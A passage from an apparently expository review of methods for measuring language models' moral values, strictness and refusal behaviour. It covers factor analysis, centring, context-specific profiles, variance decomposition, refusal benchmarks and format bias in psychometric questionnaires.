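| Risk-taking | Challenge (0.81), boldness (0.80), adventure (0.80) | 0.92 |
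| Rule-following | Realism (0.71), order (0.69), responsibility (0.68) | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence (0.60), impact (0.53), proactivity (0.46) | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity (0.71), evidence-based (0.65), logic (0.62) | 0.72 |

Alpha rises with the number of words as well as with how closely they correlate, which helps explain why it is much higher for the first factor, social responsibility (more than 40 words), than for the last, rationality (four words). The average correlation between two words, worked back from the usual formula, is roughly 0.34 in the first factor and 0.39 in the last. Ye and colleagues had also removed some words to improve reliability, which tends to raise alpha.

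Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. This pattern resembles a strictness scale running from cautious to daring, but it may reflect the system prompts rather than differences between models. The table's 693 rows came from 33 models, each answering under 21 system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the other 20 told the model to desire something, such as obeying all rules and laws or having an exciting life. If all 33 models had been identical, the table would still have contained 21 personas, and a factor running from rule-following to risk-taking could have appeared.

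The factors therefore describe how values vary across the roles that models play, mixed with differences between the models themselves. A factor analysis of only the 33 rows with the neutral prompt would address those differences directly, but Ye and colleagues do not report one.

Scoring may also have created some of the correlations. The same model scored every answer on every value, so it may have given equity and equality similar scores because the words mean similar things. That would produce a factor even if the models being tested had no stable values.

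The five factors poorly summarized the answers in data the researchers had held back. CFI was 0.68 and RMSEA was 0.12, both well short of the usual standards of fit. Schwartz's ten values did worse, with a CFI of 0.23.

Ye and colleagues used each model's scores on the five factors to predict which of two models would do better on a safety benchmark. They were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent using Schwartz's ten values, though the results varied enough between trials that the two ranges overlap. Higher scores for social responsibility, rule-following and rationality raised a model's predicted safety, and higher scores for risk-taking and self-competence lowered it. The prediction combined the five scores into a weighted sum, which is a single scale, so one number can be useful for predicting safety scores even when five are needed to describe the models' answers.

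### Ranking 140 statements

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the Q-sort, a method in which each participant sorts the same statements into columns of fixed size. Unlike a questionnaire, this prevents a model from endorsing everything. The study used 140 moral statements and nine columns, scored from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest), with eight statements in each outermost column and 28 in the middle one. Thirty-five people sorted the statements directly. Twelve models ranked them, and the researchers then placed the statements in columns by rank.

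For the human data, the researchers reversed the usual layout, with statements as rows and people as columns, so that each factor represents a group of people who ranked the statements alike. They found three viewpoints, which they named empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8) and liberty and accountability (5). Leaving out any one person barely changed the viewpoints. This result shows that these people differed in more than one way, but it cannot show how models differ.

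The analysis of models did not compare them with one another either. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two randomness settings. Zheng and colleagues ran a separate principal component analysis for each model and setting, with the ten repeats as rows. This gave a map of the statements for each model, which they compared with the human map. After they rotated the maps to match as closely as possible, the highest correlation between positions was 0.37, for GPT-5.1. A second measure, based on the distances between statements, reached at most 0.18.

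These low figures are difficult to interpret because the human map comes from disagreements between people, while a model's map comes from its own inconsistency between runs. There is little reason to expect the random variation in one model's rankings to resemble the differences between 35 people. Two Qwen models never varied their rankings, so the researchers could not draw maps for them, even though stable priorities should be the easiest to describe. Zheng and colleagues treat these cases as outside the method's limits, not as good or bad alignment.

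A comparison between models would need one row per model, such as its average ranking over the ten runs. The researchers calculated these averages but compared them only with the human viewpoints. The best match for each model and setting was usually weak, with a median correlation of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. Rewording the instructions changed the rankings substantially. GPT-5.1's average rankings under two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at the other, so differences between models on this test might partly reflect how each one responded to the wording.

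Q-sorts alone could not reveal a strictness axis, even with data from thousands of models. The fixed columns give every participant an average score of exactly 0 and the same spread, so no model can rate the statements as more important overall than another does.

### Keeping or removing each model's average

Researchers can remove the same information after the test by centring, which means subtracting each model's average rating from each of its ratings. Suppose three invented models, K, L and M, rate three scenes from 0 to 4.

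| Model | Cruelty | Cheating | Disloyalty | Average | Ratings after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 | 0.67, 0.67, −1.33 |
| L | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.67, 0.67, −1.33 |
| M | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67, −1.33, 0.67 |

K is one point harsher than L on every scene, the pattern expected if models differed only in strictness. After centring, their ratings are identical. A forced ranking would also treat them alike, because both put disloyalty last. L and M have the same average but condemn different things, and that difference remains after centring. An analyst who centres the ratings can therefore detect differences in models' priorities but not in their overall strictness.

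Centring also makes priorities look more opposed than they are. Once each model's ratings sum to zero, a high rating in one column has to be balanced by low ratings elsewhere. If k columns vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.2 for six foundations and −0.11 for ten values. Some correlations would therefore be negative even if, before centring, models that rated one value higher tended to rate all of them higher.

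*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used centring to compare 44 models. It asked each model to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar various replies to real questions were to its own thoughts, then subtracted the model's average rating. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. Centring is suitable for comparing priorities, but a model that strongly agreed with most replies could get the same profile as one that mildly disagreed with most. The similarity between the 44 profiles is therefore not evidence that the models agree overall.

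Keeping the averages carries the opposite risk. If some models give high ratings whatever the item, every pair of columns will tend to correlate positively, and the first factor will look like a general moral tendency. Borg and Bardi showed how strong this effect can be in people. In five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, the first principal component of raw ratings of Schwartz's values accounted for 27 to 46 per cent of the variation. It correlated between 0.978 and 0.995 with each person's average rating, so centring removed almost exactly that component.

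Researchers disagree about whether to remove each person's average rating across values. Borg and Bardi quote Schwartz's argument that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so only their relative importance matters. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centring when comparing people's priorities on Schwartz's scale, to correct for differences in how they use it. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, reviews the problems with leaving the average in. Borg and Bardi, however, argue that someone who rates every value highly may really be more guided by values than other people are, so the average can carry meaning.

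The argument for centring, which subtracts each respondent's average rating, is weaker when the ratings measure severity. A respondent who rates every value as important has not said which to follow when values conflict, but rating every act as extremely wrong does express a harsh view of each act. Subtracting the average from severity ratings would therefore remove the differences that a strictness axis describes.

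Measures of distance between models also depend on whether scores are centred. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 106 models and about 95,000 people on Schwartz's ten values. The models, especially the large commercial ones, clustered tightly, and most were further from the human average than people typically are. The researchers did not factor-analyse the models. The scores appear to be uncentred, because about a quarter of the people are in a group that scored low on all ten values, which would be impossible with centred scores.

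With uncentred scores, a large distance can reflect a difference in overall level or in priorities. GPT-4.1 was 1.03 units from the human average. It would be that far away if it scored 0.32 higher than people on every value, which is a difference only in level, or if it scored 0.73 higher on one value, 0.73 lower on another and the same on the rest, which is a difference only in priorities. Reporting the two parts separately would show how much of the gap between models and people is due to a general tendency to endorse values.

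Some tests ask for a decision instead of a rating, but there may be no stricter choice. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley, often causing some other harm or loss. All the models would kill one person to save five. A model that declined could be called strict about killing or lax about preventing deaths, so a model's tendency to pull the lever would not measure its strictness, even if that tendency were the same in every version.

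Including acts that are not wrong is a better way to separate real severity from a tendency to give high numbers. Kirgis's scenes include harmless breaches of social norms, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. A model that gives high numbers to everything should rate these highly too. Most models rated them close to 0, so their high ratings elsewhere are unlikely to come only from such a tendency. Only the Grok and Meta models rated them at least as severely as people did, so a high average is weaker evidence of strict moral judgement for those models.

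## The case for context-specific profiles

A threshold, a position on a latent factor, or a position on the strictness axis is useful for prediction only if it holds in untested contexts. The context-specific view drops this requirement. One model may consistently refuse many medical requests and few political ones when researchers test it, while another does the reverse. Separate scores for medicine and politics would then capture regular behaviour that an average hides.

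### If-then patterns in people and models

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies of the same people in different situations and reported that the correlation between their behaviour in one situation and in another was rarely above about 0.3. He therefore doubted that broad traits such as honesty or aggressiveness could predict what a person would do in a particular situation.

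Mischel and Yuichi Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that the way a person's behavior varies between situations is part of their personality. They described stable if-then patterns, in which a person behaves consistently within each kind of situation but differently across them. Their evidence included observations of children at a summer camp. Two children could be equally aggressive on average, even though one was mostly aggressive when teased by other children and the other when warned by adults.

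Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, describe Whole Trait Theory, a modified form of trait theory that treats a trait as the range of states a person passes through, with a stable average. They also told language models to be, for instance, extroverted or introverted, and compared them in four kinds of conversation. Opposite personalities differed most in small talk and joint problem-solving, and less in negotiation and emotional support. A single axis can describe this pattern, because the gap changed size but generally kept its direction.

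A model would show an if-then pattern if it refused requests more often in one context, and less often in another, than its own average and the contexts' averages predict. The pattern would also have to recur when testers wrote new requests for the same contexts. The invented model Z, which refuses 20 per cent of medical requests and 60 per cent of political ones, would have to refuse new medical and political requests at roughly the same rates.

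The comparison with people is imperfect. A person's habits form over years, but a developer can create a pattern in a model at once by adding a filter for one topic, then remove it in the next version. It is also harder to say what counts as a situation for a model. A child understands being teased, but models also change their refusals in response to a blank image, and few psychologists would call that a situation.

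Trait theorists have a further objection. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) recounts Gordon Allport's idea that different actions can express the same trait, as when an agreeable person offers reassurance in one situation and compromise in another. A cautious model might likewise refuse computer security requests but answer medical ones with warnings and advice to see a doctor. A test that counted only refusals would make this model look cautious about security and lenient about medicine.

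### Splitting a score into its parts

Whether models need profiles depends partly on how much of their behaviour is specific to a context. To measure this, researchers split each score into five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + context effect + interaction + error

The model effect is the difference between a model's average and the overall mean, and the context effect is the same for a context. The overall mean for X, Y and Z is 46.7 per cent. Z's average is 6.7 points below it, and so is the average for politics, which gives a prediction of 33.3 per cent for Z on politics. Z actually refuses 60 per cent, so the interaction is 26.7 points. The same calculation for every cell gives these interactions, in percentage points:

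| Model | Medicine | Computer security | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +13.3 | 0 | −13.3 |
| Y | +13.3 | 0 | −13.3 |
| Z | −26.7 | 0 | +26.7 |

Analysts find each part's share by squaring the deviations and adding them up over the nine cells. The total is 3,200. Model effects contribute 800 (25 per cent), context effects 267 (8 per cent) and interactions 2,133 (67 per cent).

Even the 25 per cent is not evidence of general strictness, because the model effects contribute less than half as much as the interactions. If the nine refusal rates were random numbers, the three models' averages would still differ somewhat, and the model effects would on average contribute half as much as the interactions.

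The shares also depend on which models are included. Without Z, the interactions disappear, and model effects account for 27 per cent of the variation and context effects for 73 per cent. X and Y have interactions in the table only because Z's unusual rates shift the context averages.

A large interaction does not always rule out a strictness axis. Suppose one model refuses 50 per cent of requests in one context and 95 per cent in another, and a second model's log odds of refusal are higher by 1 in both. The second model then refuses 73 and 98 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to 3. The decomposition shows an interaction, even though one number describes the difference between the models. Models contradict the axis only if which one is stricter changes between contexts, as it does for Y and Z.

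A large interaction does not always call for a full profile. All the interactions in the table follow one pattern, medicine against politics, in different amounts. If the average for each context were known, two numbers per model would reproduce every refusal rate: the model's average and its lean towards one of these contexts. This would fit the view that models differ on a few dimensions. Full profiles are necessary only when the interactions follow too many patterns for a few dimensions to summarise.

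### Telling an interaction from chance

The calculation treated the refusal rates as exact. In a real test they contain error, which we can't distinguish from interaction with only one result per cell. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects models' scores, has the same problem. It can separate sensitivity to wording from variation between runs only if models answer each version several times. Otherwise the measured sensitivity includes variation between runs, so it is an upper limit.

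Agreement between repeated runs shows only that a result is reliable for that model and that prompt, because a model's peculiar reaction to a prompt recurs in every run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains this limit with generalizability theory, a method for estimating how far a score carries over to other acceptable test conditions. If Z refuses the same 12 of 20 political requests every time, it may be strict about politics in general or only about those 12 requests. Testers need new political requests to find out.

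Chance inflates the measured interaction more when there are fewer requests. If X, Y and Z each answered 20 requests per context, chance alone would on average add an apparent interaction about a fifth as large as the real one. With five requests per context, it would add one about four fifths as large as the real one.

Few safety studies report a full decomposition of the variation in their scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) analysed five models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds, which are programs that manage how a model works through a task. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 58.8 per cent of the variation that the analysis treated as random. The generalizability coefficient, which estimates the share of variation in models' average scores that would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds, was 0.251.

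With so few models, the 95 per cent interval for this coefficient ran from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anywhere from nearly useless to quite reliable. The benchmarks also measured different kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Part of the interaction may therefore arise because sycophancy is a separate dimension, rather than because models apply different standards in different contexts.

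When models perform one task on many texts, how high or low they score overall matters about as much as how they react to particular texts. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several qualities. Differences between the texts accounted for 34.4 per cent of the variation in scores, and overall differences between the models for 33.4 per cent. The remaining 32.2 per cent combined chance with the models' differing reactions to particular texts. Sunkavalli found a similar balance in Brazilian essays, even after repeated marking had removed the noise.

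Reactions to individual texts do not necessarily form a profile, though. Sunkavalli's judges disagreed a good deal about particular essays, but most of this disagreement averaged out within a topic. A large interaction between models and single prompts is therefore weak evidence that models need a separate score for each context.

### Over 300,000 conflicts between values

The largest search for differences in models' priorities, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), used requests that set two values against each other. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations. They had three models write a request that made it hard to satisfy both values in a pair, plus versions in which the user clearly favoured one. One example asks whether an internet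 company should charge poor rural communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers used these to score the models' answers. They counted disagreement as high if the standard deviation of the scores for either value was at least 1.5, as when six models score 5 and six score 2.

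Of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 produced high disagreement. For the high-disagreement requests, the researchers counted how often each model expressed values that set it apart from the others. Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI models for efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini for emotional depth. The researchers group Grok with OpenAI on efficiency in the paper's introduction, but with Gemini on emotional depth in the results section and their summary.

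These priorities do not form a scale from lenient to strict. Ethical responsibility might belong at the strict end, but emotional depth has no obvious place. The priorities are not clearly context-specific either, because a preference that a developer's models show across thousands of unrelated requests looks more like a general trait. A few dimensions could describe a handful of such traits. Values with no clear pattern by developer are better evidence for profiles. For example, some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others.

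The choice of requests exaggerates the differences. Dropping computer security, the context on which X, Y and Z disagree least, raises the interaction from 67 to 73 per cent of the variation and lowers the model effect from 25 to 18 per cent, though no model has changed its behaviour. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues kept the requests with the most disagreement and favoured the more divisive ones when removing near-duplicates. Each model also answered each request only once, so some requests qualified because one model happened to give an unusual answer. Their counts describe how models differ on requests where they disagree, but don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

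A smaller part of the study measures more directly how often the stricter of two models becomes the more lenient one. Three models judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published rules. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as violations or doubtful cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3, an OpenAI model, 35.5 per cent. If Claude and o3 differed only in strictness, Claude would flag everything o3 flagged plus another 12.6 per cent of the responses, and the two would disagree only on those. They actually disagreed on 32.5 per cent, so Claude was the stricter judge of about 23 per cent of the responses and o3 of about 10 per cent.

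Claude, for instance, objected to a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, while o3 accepted it. But o3 objected to the lack of a disclaimer in an explanation of how banks assess loans, and Claude did not. Some reversals could be chance, since a model may not give the same verdict twice, but the researchers checked cases of disagreement and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules. A single scale would correctly rank Claude as stricter overall, but using that ranking to predict which judge was stricter on a given response would be wrong for about three in ten of the responses on which they disagreed.

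### Changing the situation in a dilemma

Researchers can isolate the effect of a situation by changing one feature of a dilemma and keeping the rest the same. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, would prevent harm. They wrote up to three variations of each, which spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with varied question formats and option orders, which reduces the influence of chance and wording.

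Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift did not depend on how willing a model had been at first. In a regression of each variation on the original dilemmas, the slope was close to 1, so a model that started 10 points more willing than another tended to stay about 10 points more willing. This favours a single axis, because the differences between models largely persisted when the situation changed.

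The slope describes the overall trend, but individual models can depart from it. Most models responded most strongly when the variation spelled out the benefits, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and personal ties. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios and found that personal ties moved them most. Matching people's average judgements was separate from matching their if-then patterns, since models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift in the same way. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched people's judgements on only 35 per cent of the original scenarios, yet its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering.

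In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the relative priority ten models gave each value when rating abstract statements and when making concrete choices. The models first completed a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values, in which they rated short descriptions of people with different values. They then answered 1,440 questions about conflicts in public, professional and personal life, such as whether a government should monitor all data to prevent terrorism.

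The models mostly changed in the same direction. Benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, while power and conformity fell in nine. On average across the ten values, 7.8 models moved with the majority, compared with about 6.2 if each had moved at random. Such a shared change is a context effect and gives no reason to keep separate profiles for comparing models. Achievement and security are better candidates for an interaction between model and context, because each rose in five models and fell in the other five. The study cannot show whether any model is stricter overall, since the researchers subtracted each model's average score.

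The answer format can also act as a context. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConflictScope, a program that takes a list of values and writes scenarios in which two of them conflict. It ranks a model's values from its free-text replies to a simulated user. In these open-ended conversations, models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy, than they did in multiple-choice questions. Even if all models shifted equally and so kept the same order, a multiple-choice profile would overstate how protective each one is in conversation.

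Developers can also change these priorities, just as they can move a refusal threshold. A system prompt that ranked values in detail brought models' behaviour 14 per cent closer to that ranking. A profile therefore describes a model under particular instructions.

### Refusals by kind of harm

Models clearly refuse some kinds of harmful request more often than others. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories. The average rate of non-compliance was 95 per cent for prompts about violent crime but 47 per cent for prompts seeking specialised advice, such as medical or financial advice. Individual models complied fully or partly with between 8 and 38 per cent of all the prompts. A single strictness scale allows for both the differences between categories and the differences between models.

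Evidence of interactions between model and harm category requires results broken down by both. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants with spoken requests involving six types of harm and compared each model's rate of unsafe responses for each type with that model's own average. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 28.2 percentage points below its average for physical harm and 17.2 points above it for psychological harm. Muse Spark 1.2 gave far fewer unsafe responses overall but was also unusually weak on psychological harm, while Gemma 4 E4B was weak on privacy.

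Some of this variation could be common to all the models. A model's deviation from its own average combines the context effect, which all the models share, with the interaction between that model and the context. If every model handles psychological harm badly, the weakness of Gemini and Muse Spark there does not distinguish them from the others. Subtracting the average deviation across models for each type of harm would leave the interaction.

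Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that all twelve of their models refused more often when a request involved child grooming, an effect of context that the models shared. Claude 4 Opus rejected requests about biological risks outright much more often than requests on other topics, which the researchers attribute to a filter that Anthropic had added. OpenAI's models gave more outright rejections on chemical risks. These last two patterns look like real interactions between model and topic, though the one for Claude 4 Opus describes the model and its filter together.

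Anthropic was still strict on biology in 2026. According to *RefusalBench*, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through other providers' (95 per cent interval 5.7 to 78, allowing for the similarity of answers from the same model). The developer's country did not predict refusals. *RefusalBench* tests only biology, so it cannot show that Claude is stricter on biology than on other topics. Together with the earlier comparison between topics, however, it suggests that this part of Claude's profile has lasted through several versions.

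Models also differ in how they refuse. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 per cent. Li and colleagues later collected new responses from 13 of their models, using both old and new prompts. The rates of stylistic features, such as apologies and offers of other help, correlated at 0.977 with the original rates. That correlation overstates how distinctive the styles are, because some features are common or rare in every model. But the rates changed by only 3.4 percentage points on average, much less than some of the differences between models. Qwen3-8B, for example, apologised in 14 per cent of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61 per cent.

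### Whether category scores carry over to another benchmark

If a model has a profile, its score for fraud on one benchmark should predict its score for fraud on another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested this with 13 open models and five benchmarks whose categories all derive from AI companies' usage policies. For each category, they calculated the correlation between different benchmarks' rankings of the models. They compared this with the correlation between that category's ranking and the rankings for other categories in the same benchmark. If the categories measure distinct tendencies, the first correlation should be higher.

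| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first correlation was higher in only four of the ten categories, the two at the top of the table plus physical harm and economic harm. The largest margin was 0.03, too small to mean much with 13 models. For fraud, both correlations were above 0.8, so a model's results on other harms in the same benchmark predict its place on fraud about as well as its fraud score on another benchmark does, which is what a single axis would produce.

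The choice of models may have made a single axis seem to fit better than it otherwise would. Three of the 13 models had been altered to remove refusals, and two of these stayed near the unsafe end of the ranking in every condition. Without such extreme models, the benchmarks might have shown clearer differences between how models handle fraud and how they handle malware.

The last three rows create a problem for profiles as well as for the axis. A model's privacy score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its privacy score on another, so a hospital that chose a model for its strong privacy score might find that it doesn't protect privacy in the hospital's own cases. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name only and call the analysis exploratory. One benchmark's privacy category may cover requests to explain how surveillance works, while another's covers requests to find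 someone's personal details. A model could treat each kind of request consistently but treat the two kinds differently, in which case the category is too broad.

### How finely to divide contexts

Splitting privacy into surveillance and personal details might make the profile accurate, but contexts can be split this way after every failure. Medicine can be split into drug doses, abortion and self-diagnosis, and each of these can be split again by user or language. Once every request is its own context, the profile is only a list of the model's answers, which fits past results perfectly but can't predict new ones.

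Some fine distinctions between contexts are real. *PowerBench* cites a finding by Pan and Xu (2026) that Chinese developers' models are more likely to refuse a question about Chinese politics when it is asked in Chinese than in English. On PowerBench's own requests, which do not concern Chinese politics, 22 models refused the Chinese versions at about the average rate across eight languages. A profile with one score for Chinese and another for politics could miss this pattern because it depends on the combination of language and topic.

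No list of values or topics settles how finely to divide them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues started with 3,307 values, which form about 5.5 million pairs, and sampled fewer than 3 per cent of those pairs. To compare developers, they grouped the values into 26 categories. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* reused their data and used a language model to merge similar labels, which left 2,940. Rankings built from these data predicted models' behaviour on new questions only some of the time.

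Each division also leaves fewer requests per context, which increases the error in each score. Statisticians correct for this by moving each context score part of the way towards the value predicted from the model's average and the context's average. They move less reliable scores further. Suppose interactions in a model pool are typically 15 percentage points, and Z's measured refusal rate on politics is 60 per cent while the predicted value is 33. With 20 political requests, the best estimate is about 51 per cent, and with five it is about 42. A profile with many contexts tested on only a few requests therefore moves towards the single-axis description until more data is collected.

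Justifying a division of requests requires fixing it in advance and checking whether it improves predictions for new requests. Stewart and colleagues came close to this when they compared dividing HarmBench requests into three groups with dividing them into seven topics. They tested both divisions on responses from the same benchmark, though, so even a division that improved predictions there might not do so on a different test. A stricter check would estimate each model's profile from one team's requests and test it on another team's requests, written to the same definitions.

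## The case that measured profiles reflect the test more than the model

The first four positions all assume that test scores reflect the models' values. The fifth is that much of the difference between models' scores comes from how each model handles the format of the test, such as a rating scale or a pair of options labelled A and B. This would undermine both single scores and profiles, because scoring each context separately does not remove the effect of the format.

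The main evidence is format bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the question's content. Suppose a model rates its agreement with moral statements from 1 to 5 and always answers 4. It would agree both that lying is always wrong and that small lies do no harm. It would therefore look strict on a questionnaire of statements like the first and lenient on one of statements like the second.

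### Forward- and reverse-worded questions

Questionnaire designers guard against this by wording some items in reverse. A test of neuroticism, for example, may include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this contrast to test 56 models, 46 of them open-weight. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task measuring one aspect of personality or risk-taking. They treat each answer as a combination of a trait (the attribute the instrument is meant to measure), a bias and some noise. If m is the midpoint of the scale, a model's average answers to forward-worded items (Rf) and reverse-worded items (Rr) should be, apart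 from noise,

Rf = trait + bias

Rr = 2m − trait + bias

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias pushes them in the same direction. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait, which gives

trait = m + ½(Rf − Rr)

bias = ½(Rf + Rr) − m

On a five-point scale, m is 3. A model that averages 4.2 on forward-worded items and 3.8 on reverse-worded ones has a trait score of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0. It is almost neutral on the trait but tends to agree with items worded in either direction.

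Across a whole group, forward and reverse averages will correlate negatively if the members differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. Meyer and colleagues calculated this correlation for five personality traits, with 20,993 people as a comparison group.

| Trait | Correlation across models | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
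| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

If trait and format bias are independent and the averages contain little noise, format bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the differences, where r is the correlation. On these assumptions, it accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models on these traits, and for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people.

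The correlations are still between 0.55 and 0.74 without the five models that gave the same answer to every item. Dropping the reverse-worded items that contain a negation barely changed the result, so trouble with words like "not" does not explain it either. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) similarly reports that some models favour "yes" on yes/no questions and others favour "no". Applying the same correction to every model would therefore not remove the bias.

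These percentages are shares, so they do not show how large the bias is. If models hardly differed in the trait, even a small bias would account for most of the differences between them. There is some evidence that models are unusually alike. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked models for advice on everyday dilemmas and told them to commit to one course of action. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, on average at least 83 per cent of ten models from different families gave the same advice.

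### Making a profile by choosing the questions

When testers reverse the scoring of reverse-worded items and average all the items, bias cancels out only if half the items are reverse-worded. If a share p of the items is reverse-worded, the score is trait + bias × (1 − 2p). The table shows this score for the model from the example, called P here, and for another invented model, Q, with a trait of 3.6 and a bias of −0.5.

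| Reverse-worded items | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| A quarter | 3.7 | 3.35 |
| Half | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| All | 2.2 | 4.1 |

If a high score means harsh moral judgement, P is the stricter model on the first two tests and Q on the other two. A questionnaire could also make P look strict about disloyalty and lenient about unfairness by using forward-worded items for disloyalty and reverse-worded items for unfairness. P would then seem to have a context-specific profile, even though its trait and bias are the same in both contexts.

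Meyer and colleagues found this instability in real models by scoring forward-worded and reverse-worded items separately. The bias is half the gap between the two profiles. On their scale, bias averaged 0.48 in open-weight models and 0.23 in proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

The usual reliability checks do not catch the problem, because a model that always leans toward the same response is very consistent. On instruments with few or no reverse-worded items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the answers hardly agreed with one another, and alpha was negative. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-worded items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

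Repeating a test does not reveal this bias either. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and in English. The profiles were reproducible enough to identify which model had produced them. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is also stable, especially within one type of instrument, so a model could be recognisable by its bias.

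Shao and colleagues also found that 13.3 per cent of items received no valid answer, even after retries. The rate ranged from 1.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2, so scores based only on answered items can cover different questions for different models. The two Claude models left only about 3 per cent unanswered, although Claude models are among the most likely to refuse in *RefusalBench*. Some of the missing answers may be formatting failures rather than refusals.

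Scoring errors can also exaggerate format bias. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an audit of models used as stand-ins for survey respondents. The original analysis scored GPT-5.4 mini at +1.29 for leaning towards agreement, but it had not reversed the model's answers to reverse-worded items, and its index did not measure agreement. With both mistakes corrected, the model leaned towards agreement by only 0.21 standard deviations.

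### A large first component with another meaning

Even a component that dominates tests on many topics may have little to do with strictness. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, emotion, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis. The first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation between models, and the second for 12.0 per cent. A single factor also accounted for 47 per cent in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis of eight safety benchmarks.

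The component in the questionnaires seems to reflect how readily a model claims to have inner experiences, such as feelings and bodily sensations. Models at the opposite end were more likely to give socially desirable answers. Two other checks support this interpretation.

Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer again as a typical human would, which lets a model describe feelings without claiming to have them. They then scored each model's original answers, giving the most weight to items where this instruction had most reduced disagreement between models. These scores correlated at 0.86 with the first component.

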